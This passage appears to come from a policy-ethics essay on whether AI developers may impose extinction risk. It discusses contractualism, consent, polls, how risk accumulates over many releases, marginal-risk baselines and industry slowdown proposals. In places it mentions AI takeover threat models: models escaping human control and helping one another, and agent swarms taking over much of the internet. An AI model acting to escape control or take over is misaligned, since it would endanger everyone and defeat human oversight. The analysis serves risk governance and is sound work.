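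The *ex post* form, however, may bring back the problem of paralysis. It seems to forbid flying, because aircraft occasionally crash onto people on the ground, who lose far more than any passenger would by staying at home. In *The Luckless and the Doomed*, Sune Holm defends the *ex post* form as a viable option and considers how its supporters could best answer this problem. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

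We can see how the two forms treat an AI release by comparing the extinction case with a hypothetical release that gives each of eight billion people an independent 0.01% chance of death.

| | Separate risks | Everyone dies together |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Expected deaths | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | Almost 100% | 0.01% |
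| Likeliest number of deaths | About 800,000 | None |

*Ex ante* contractualism treats the two releases alike, because each person's prospects are the same. It would permit both if everyone gained enough to make a 1 in 10,000 chance of death worthwhile. The simplest *ex post* view would still forbid both if the model offered only convenience and money, because anyone who died would lose far more than anyone would by going without the model.

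But this simple *ex post* view forbids anything that might kill someone, however unlikely the death. A more workable version discounts each loss by the chance that somebody will suffer it. If people face separate risks, that chance is almost 100%, so the discount barely weakens the objection. If everyone would die together, the chance that somebody dies is 0.01%, the same as the chance that any given person dies, so the discounted objection is only as strong as the *ex ante* one.

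Under the discounted version, a gamble with everyone's life is therefore easier to justify than 800,000 scattered deaths. Many people would think the gamble is harder to justify, since humanity would survive the scattered deaths.

*Ex ante* contractualism also has trouble with extinction because it never adds different people's objections together. Suppose the model would raise one patient's chance of survival by one percentage point and bring everyone else only small conveniences. Nobody else's chance of survival falls by more than 0.01 percentage points, so the patient has the strongest individual claim. *Ex ante* contractualism would then favour the release, even though it would cause 800,000 expected deaths to save a hundredth of an expected life. A contractualist can reply that being justifiable to each person is only part of morality, but the developer would then need more than contractualism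 to defend its decision.

Contractualists also disagree about what victims should receive. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer expects compensation to be an important part of any compromise between banning useful but risky activities and allowing them. He argues that *ex ante* contractualism cannot explain why victims should be compensated. If the risk was acceptable to them beforehand, it is hard to see what complaint they still have when the harm occurs. This disagreement matters for an AI disaster with survivors, but human extinction would leave no one to compensate, so the compromise would be impossible on either view.

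### Individual and collective consent

The theories so far concern what could be justified to people, but one could also ask people whether they consent. In medicine, a patient must understand the risks of an operation and may refuse it. Häggström finds it plausible at first glance that the head of an AI company acts immorally by risking other people's lives without this kind of informed consent.

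He recognises, however, that the idea is hard to extend to large projects, and cites a 2006 argument by Hansson. If everyone affected has to agree, each person has a veto, and among eight billion people someone will certainly use it, so no project that affects many people could go ahead. But Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call any weaker procedure informed consent, because such a procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

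Vetoes can also block every option at once. One person might refuse the risk of releasing the model, while a patient who hopes it will lead to a cure refuses the risk of waiting. The usual reply is that only the release needs consent, because the developer creates that danger, whereas the patient would be ill even if the developer did not exist. People who care only about outcomes reject this distinction, but it matters to anyone who believes people have a right not to have risks imposed on them.

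Some philosophers replace actual consent with the consent people would give under ideal conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps, because nobody has shown that people who follow different rules for dealing with risk would reach the same agreement. Bostrom and Häggström, for example, are both careful thinkers, but they disagree about how much risk an ordinary person should accept for a much longer life.

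Häggström concludes that individual consent is the wrong standard, but that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". This would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition held. He adds that the companies' plans, even if they succeed, are likely to disrupt the labour market and transform the rest of society. The public's claim to a say therefore doesn't depend on a high estimate of extinction risk.

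Democratic authority is different from consent. When a majority approves a nuclear power station, the minority has not agreed to the danger, but it had an equal say and the decision may still bind it. A vote therefore avoids the veto that each person would have if everyone's consent were required. A vote on an extinction risk also has a safeguard that many votes lack, because the majority would face the same danger as the minority, though it could still keep most of the benefits.

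Defenders of AI companies can reply that technologies have rarely had democratic consent. No electorate voted to permit the printing press, the car or the internet, and a society that insisted on a vote might have gone without them for a long time. This is a good reason not to require a referendum on every invention, but it doesn't show that a company may impose a risk of extinction. The earlier technologies were much less dangerous, and people could correct mistakes. After cars killed many people, legislatures introduced speed limits and required seat belts. Voters have also sometimes decided whether a technology should be used. In 1978 Austrians narrowly voted against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never operated.

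A company might instead argue that the public has tacitly consented, because elected governments could have banned its models and chose not to. This argument has some force where a legislature has debated the danger and passed a law, even one that lets companies set their own limits. It has much less where voters did not know about the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September after millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Any consent the public gave before then was not well informed. The farmer has never used a chatbot, and using one would not amount to accepting a risk of extinction anyway.

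### People abroad and people not yet born

Even a well-informed American vote would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. American voters have the authority to make laws for the United States, but not to accept a danger on behalf of Nigerians or Indonesians. Häggström thinks the closest analogy in the literature is geoengineering, in which one country might try to cool the planet and change the climate for everyone.

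Foreign governments could accept the risk for their own citizens by treaty. If every government had to agree, any one of about 200 could veto the decision, just as any one of eight billion people could if everyone's individual consent were required. If a majority of governments were enough, a tiny state's vote might count as much as India's. Some governments also do not represent the people they rule. Still, a risk limit that most governments had debated and approved would have much more legitimacy than one a company had chosen for itself, even without everyone's consent.

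People not yet born can't vote or consent, so someone has to act for them. Parents may accept a dangerous operation for a child if it is in the child's interest, but not because the parents would profit from it. By the same standard, a government acting as trustee for children who will be born in the next few years could accept a risk for the sake of their health, but not just to benefit today's investors.

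The people who would never be born if humanity went extinct are harder to include, because it is unclear that anyone would suffer the loss of their lives. Theories of rights, Hansson's rule and contractualism all begin with the person a risk endangers, so they give these possible people little or no weight. The calculations of total benefits discussed earlier can give them overwhelming weight. Someone who rejects both results could say that humanity's survival matters for its own sake, which is a reason for caution that doesn't depend on anyone's consent.

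### What the public says about the risk

A survey can't consent for people who did not take part, but it can show whether a company's claim that the public accepts a risk is plausible. Politico commissioned a poll from the research firm Public First in mid-September 2026, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the main American results, and 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds some details and figures from other countries. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll that the magazine The Argument conducted more than three months earlier.

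The other surveys concern particular kinds of AI or particular policies. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans about generative AI, such as ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants superintelligence banned for now, asked Americans about "expert-level" AI. *Polls and surveys*, a list compiled by the campaign group PauseAI, includes a YouGov poll of British adults.

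| Survey | Who took part | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico poll, reported by The Blaze and 72news.ru | 2,064 US adults, online | Risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small 15%, none 7% |
| The same poll | The same people | Whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
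| The Argument poll, reported by Jain | 3,008 registered US voters | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | Likely 27% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Americans | Generative AI's effects on society | Very or extremely risky 40.3%, very or extremely beneficial 21.7% |
| The same survey | Americans | Generative AI's effects on themselves | Very or extremely risky 23%, very or extremely beneficial 21.1% |
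| Future of Life Institute | Americans | Whether to develop expert-level AI | Never, or only once shown to be safe and controllable: a majority. In favour: just under 10% |
| YouGov poll, listed by PauseAI | British adults | A law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release | In favour 87% |

These answers make it hard to claim that the American public has accepted a risk of extinction, but they are not evidence about how large the risk is. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* likewise warns against treating majority opinion in the Politico poll as a good guide to reality.

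The answers also don't show that the public wants AI development to stop. In the Politico sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may tolerate the risk, while others may be unsure or doubt that a pause would work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

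The Argument's poll is a reason not to read too much into people's stated fears. Although 27% of voters thought extinction likely, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most people who sincerely expected to be killed would presumably treat it as urgent. But these voters may have thought voting would make no difference, and the poll came before the wider public debate in September.

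The Wisconsin figures are relevant to Hansson's rule because they separate people's own interests from society's. About as many respondents saw great benefits for themselves as great risks. For society, almost twice as many saw great risks as great benefits. If people are right about their own interests, a developer can't assume that the system already works to everyone's advantage.

Opinion in other rich countries seems similar. The Politico poll covered 12,407 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. 72news.ru gives figures of 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France and 45.1% for Germany. It describes these as the shares of people worried about uncontrolled AI, but its American figure, 47.7%, matches the share of Americans who wanted a pause, so the other figures are probably answers to that question too. None of the six countries is poor, so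 the poll did not reach people like the farmer.

The questions in the table don't measure how large a chance of extinction people would accept. One person may call a 1% chance "moderate" while another uses the word for 30%. The 87% support for a law requiring proof of safety doesn't show what chance people would accept either, because the summary doesn't include how much proof they had in mind. A more useful survey would describe the benefits of a release and ask what chance of extinction people would accept in return. Their answers might still depend on whether the question described the 0.01% case as a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies or as 800,000 expected deaths.

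## Risk added up over many releases and many developers

Accepting a small chance of human extinction for one AI release does not commit a person to accepting it again for the next. Häggström makes this point about the Faust parameter, the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. If OpenAI considered a 2% risk acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably accept the same risk for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and other companies would accept it for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

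### How the risks accumulate

Suppose each of n releases has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the releases are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p at 2%, this comes to 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35, so Häggström's "few dozen" is right. A stricter limit on each release slows the growth of the total risk but does not stop it. If twelve companies each released four models a year, and every model only just met the illustrative limit of 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.7% in the first year and 21% over five years.

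The releases may not be independent, however. Developers train their models in similar ways, so a single unknown fact about those methods could make all the models dangerous or all of them safe. Suppose there is an even chance that every release carries a 4% risk and an even chance that none carries any. The risk of any one release, considered alone, is still 2%. But the total after 35 releases is

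0.5 × (1 − 0.96<sup>35</sup>) ≈ 38%

instead of 51%, and it can never rise above 50%.

If the releases share an unknown danger, each uneventful one is some evidence that the danger isn't there. After ten of them, the probability that the models are dangerous falls from 50% to 40%, and the risk of the eleventh release falls from 2% to 1.6%. After 35, the risk of the next release is about 0.8%. If every release were instead known to carry an independent 2% risk, the 35th would still carry a 2% risk after 34 uneventful releases.

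A developer can use this reasoning only if the next model resembles the earlier ones. If the first release instead carries a 0.01% risk and the risk doubles with each release, the tenth carries about 5%, which is half of the total risk from all ten. The first nine releases would probably be uneventful anyway, so they would give the developer little warning or reassurance about the tenth.

### Risk budgets

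A regulator could set a limit on the total risk and then divide it among the releases. Suppose governments allowed the whole industry a 1% chance, over ten years, of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. At 48 releases a year, each could carry a risk of about 0.002%, a fifth of the developer's estimate in the running example. A company whose model needed a larger share would have to make it safer or release fewer models. American regulators did something similar when they set a single combined limit for rocket launches.

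The regulator could add up the estimates without knowing whether the risks are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The total would be either right or too high. This works only if the individual estimates are sound and include what a model might do in combination with others.

Limiting each company separately is not enough. Under the monthly limit for each leading company that the AI Futures Project proposed, one company that used an allowance of 1% a month would create a risk of about 11% over a year. If five companies did so independently, the risk would be

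1 − e<sup>−0.6</sup> ≈ 45%.

A budget that resets every decade has the same weakness over a longer period, since 1% per decade adds up to almost 10% in a century. The total stays small only if the risk keeps falling. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 2%. A developer that wants to accept some risk now therefore has to explain why later models will be safer even though they will be more capable.

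The main difficulty is that the budget is made up of estimates, and a company close to its share can adjust its estimates to stay within it, just as it can to get below a limit on a single release. Regulators would also have to divide the budget. Equal shares would treat a company with one cautious release like a company with ten careless ones, and giving the whole budget to existing companies would shut out new ones. None of the AI laws discussed earlier sets such a total or gives anyone the power to refuse a release because other companies have used it up.

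### The unilateralist's curse

Without such a power, each developer decides for itself, and a dangerous ability becomes available as soon as the most optimistic developer thinks it is safe. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

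The problem does not require anyone to be selfish or careless. Suppose five developers could each release a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release acceptable. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41%.

With ten developers, it would be 65%. Likewise, if the three people in the running example each ran a company that had the model, its release would depend on the 0.01% estimate alone. Pooling the three estimates would make no difference unless the most optimistic company agreed to act on the pooled estimate.

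Bostrom and his co-authors want people in this position to follow a principle of conformity, which discourages them from acting alone. They could decide together, or each could agree to follow a procedure such as a majority vote even when they disagree with the result. If at least three of the five developers had to approve the release, the chance of wrongly releasing the model would fall from 41% to about 0.9%.

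A developer can also apply the principle alone by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. Suppose half of all such models are dangerous and each developer independently judges them correctly 90% of the time. A developer that finds its model acceptable should be 90% confident that it is safe. If it then learns that the four other developers studied the same kind of model and all judged it too dangerous, the chance that the model is safe falls to 1 in 730. But rivals may have held back for other reasons, perhaps because their models weren't ready, in which case their inaction is much weaker evidence of danger.

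These figures assume that the developers make independent mistakes. Companies that rely on the same tests may make the same mistake, which a vote would not catch. A vote among companies that all profit from releases is also hardly impartial. Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem of blocking safe models. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, they would block it 41% of the time. The developer most likely to release a dangerous model is also probably the least willing to follow any of these rules.

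### "Others will do it anyway"

A developer whose rivals are less cautious may decide that restraint is pointless, because one more model adds almost no danger if terrorists can already get the same help elsewhere. The developer then considers only its marginal risk, which is how much its release changes the risk relative to a chosen baseline, instead of how likely a catastrophe is overall. Marginal risk can be tiny even when the total risk is very high.

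The argument that releasing a model adds little risk is sometimes a good one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies it to models whose files anyone can download. A new model that only repeats what cheap, accessible tools can already do adds minimal risk, so withholding it would deprive users of its benefits and protect hardly anyone. But the framework also notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available, and that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm a model might do later.

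Koessler and colleagues likewise prefer to measure marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI that escapes human control. They want companies to state marginal risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise adds many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to the risk their models add beyond the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, well before it changed its pledge to pause, it could consider loosening them whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds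 without equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed a similar step under stricter conditions. The company had to rigorously confirm that the rival lacked comparable safeguards, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework formally lets the company justify deployment by comparing its marginal risk with competitors.

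### How the baseline moves

The result of a marginal risk assessment depends heavily on the baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) contrast a world without modern AI, such as one with only 2023 technology, with a world that already includes the most dangerous models available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which they meant. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes a similar choice between a fixed historical standard and the current level of risk.

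Suppose each new model adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a company may release any model that appears to add less than 0.1 points. (Both figures are invented.) The twentieth model would look very different against different baselines:

| Baseline | Risk the twentieth model appears to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The world before the first model | 1 percentage point | Fail |
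| The nineteen models already released | 0.05 percentage points | Pass |
| The same, plus an equivalent model that a rival will supposedly release anyway | About zero | Pass |

With the second baseline, every release passes and the total risk rises without limit. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may appear only slightly riskier than the last while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and her co-authors call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, in which one careless company causes the others to weaken their safeguards quickly. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would make such a race less severe, but the least careful company would still determine how far the others could weaken their safeguards.

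Both papers describe how risk could rise, but neither measured an actual rise. There are some signs of the behaviour that would cause one. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure. But a company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, so counting revisions doesn't show how much risk they added.

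Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A developer could also report its model's risk against both a fixed and a current baseline. The open-weight framework shows why a current baseline alone is not enough. Under that framework, models well below the best closed ones need only light checks, but as the closed models improve, a model "well below" them may eventually be more dangerous than anything available today.

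### When the argument works

The case for lowering safeguards because a rival's are weak depends on facts the developer may be unable to check. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, for example, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. Public claims about a rival's model may exaggerate its abilities, and some of its safeguards may be secret. A developer could therefore overestimate the danger of a rival's model and weaken its own protections for no good reason.

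Even with perfect information, the total risk from deliberate misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing by using both models instead of one. For example, an attacker who has heard only of the more famous model gains a great deal if its developer removes a filter, even if an obscure rival never had one.

Harmful accidents tend to increase with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot can harm people who never used the first. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues suggest that two models with a 1% risk each could roughly double the danger, and that escaped models might also help one another. Marginal risk is therefore a good measure when an equally useful model is already freely available, nobody can withdraw it, and further copies or users add little harm, but a poor one when the alternative model is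 only predicted.

A forecast of what rivals will do can also be self-fulfilling. Koessler and her co-authors warn that if companies count the risk from systems they expect competitors to build, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. For example, two companies might both prefer to wait, but each believe that the other is about to release. Each would calculate that its own release adds little risk, so both would release, and each would then take the other's release as proof that its forecast was right.

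### Who is responsible for the rest of the risk

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that we don't accept this reasoning elsewhere. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, that risk doesn't become acceptable because a second laboratory is just as careless. The post also argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the risk should be at least about a tenth.

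A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* answers with an example. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. Whoever gets there first decides humanity's fate. The risk of extinction with all three at work, and after one withdraws, is

(1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>) × 90% ≈ 89% and (1 − 0.2<sup>2</sup>) × 90% ≈ 86%.

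The commenter is right that a developer's marginal risk can be much less than a third or even a tenth of the total. In the example, any one developer's withdrawal would reduce the risk by only about 3 percentage points. But if all three withdrew, their 89% risk would disappear. The three marginal risks add up to only about 9 points, so if each developer is held responsible only for its marginal risk, nobody is responsible for most of the total.

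Williams and colleagues draw a legal parallel with a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can say that the worker would have become ill even without its mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable. A small marginal risk may mean that one company can't prevent a catastrophe by stopping, but that alone doesn't justify the company's taking part in causing one.

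The commenter's example can also support taking part in the race. If one of the three developers had a 50% chance of making its AI safe, the risk would be about 76% with that developer in the race and 86% if it withdrew. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives a similar reason for founding the company. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk if it built AI carefully and other companies copied its safety practices.

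That may be true, but only if the careful developer makes the field safer without speeding it up too much. Amodei admits these aims conflict, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates their work. Every developer can also believe it is the careful one. If all three in the example joined for this reason and only one was right, the other two would have made the world more dangerous.

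### Proposals to slow down together

If each company would slow down if its rivals did, the companies need an agreement and a way to check that everyone follows it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed both in September. Amodei had become worried because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

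He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

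Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second is harder because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. Amodei thinks a slowdown is useful now but would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

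Leaders of competing companies welcomed the essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would prevent some misuse but would not remove the risk from models that companies use internally.

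Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes how Amodei combined the slowdown with support for restrictions on chip exports to China, which made that reaction more likely. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help in an emergency but does not limit what either country builds.

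In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them as risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally; independent tests, with the government able to block unsafe models; embedded evaluators; a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is allowed to help develop its successor; and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

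In the formula for cumulative risk, tests and thresholds would limit p, the risk of each model, while a waiting period would limit n, the number of models. A 90-day wait would allow each company about four successive generations a year. If each generation carried a 0.1% risk, the company would add about 0.4% a year. But neither kind of rule limits the number of companies or caps the industry's total risk.

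Anthropic has also slowed down on its own. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved the start of the model's main training from November to January and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, though training time would make the real number much lower. The delay gives Anthropic time to improve security and alignment, but it does little about the unilateralist's curse unless other companies follow.

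Companies have also had trouble arranging the outside checks they promised. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies aren't giving them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. This matters because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals aren't using the time to overtake it.

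Critics quoted by Common Dreams want much more. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them, because the only federal bill it has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so official tests might only legitimize risky development.

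Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. A ban that companies obeyed would avoid both the accumulation of small risks and the unilateralist's curse, at least within the United States. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. His worry about other countries is a reason to seek an international agreement before stopping, but it would not justify continuing if every country with advanced AI agreed to stop, and thezvi asks whether he would support a pause in that case.
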